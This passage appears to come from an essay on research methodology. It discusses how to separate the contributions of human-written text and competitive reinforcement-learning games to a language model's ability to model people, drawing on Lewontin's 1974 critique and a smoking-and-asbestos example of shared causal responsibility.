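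Qu used a similar pattern on small released models, with three reinforcement-learning runs from each starting point. Further pretraining on a billion tokens takes a thousandth of the compute needed for a trillion, so ten repetitions are feasible.

A positive interaction would show that competition can make a model use something it learned about reviewers from text. But the cheaper version can't show whether competition could produce the gain without inherited human text, because every copy's earlier training already included a lot of text about people. For the same reason, an interaction of zero would show only that the added documents made no difference.

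The games could also start from checkpoints saved during pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics can work from surprisingly early checkpoints, and that its success depends more on the mix of pretraining data than on model size. But an early checkpoint has been trained on less of everything, including code, as well as less text about people, so comparing it with a later one can't isolate the effect of text about people.

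### When both causes are necessary

In his 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the biologist Richard Lewontin raises a deeper objection to dividing an outcome between its causes. If two men both lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask what share of the wall each man built. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but the contributions of human text and competition may be inseparable in the same way.

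*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the percentages attributed to each cause in such a case can add up to more than 100%. It cites lung cancer rates of 0.12% among workers with neither risk factor, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, about 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures would not have occurred without the smoking, and about 79% would not have occurred without the asbestos. These shares add up to 164% because many of the cancers required both exposures.

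Luo and colleagues divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%, with 51.8% for smoking, 45.6% for asbestos and 2.7% for neither. They do this by splitting responsibility equally whenever both exposures play a part. A court may need such a rule, but it comes from a judgment about fairness, not from the cancer rates.

In the invented results for an elicited human model, removing the games eliminates seven of the nine points, and removing the human text eliminates the same seven. Attributing all seven to competition would be as justified as attributing them all to text, and splitting them in half would add no information. The four scores still show what the assistant could do if developers removed either the games or the human text, which is the practical question.

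When a gain has more than one cause, researchers can divide it by what each part requires. In the last row of the invented results, two of the nine points also come from training on puzzles. Three more come from competition even when the text is filtered, and the other four require both competition and the text that the filter removes. Leaving out the games would therefore prevent seven points of the gain, while filtering the text would prevent only four.

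Lewontin also warned that this kind of analysis describes only the conditions in the study. A plant's genes can seem to matter a lot in one range of temperatures and hardly at all in another. Similarly, the four points that require text could shrink to zero if the reduced collection kept 1% of the text about people instead of 0.1%, or grow if the games were harder. Researchers should therefore report the amount of text and which games they used with the result, and if possible repeat the experiment with at least one intermediate amount of text.
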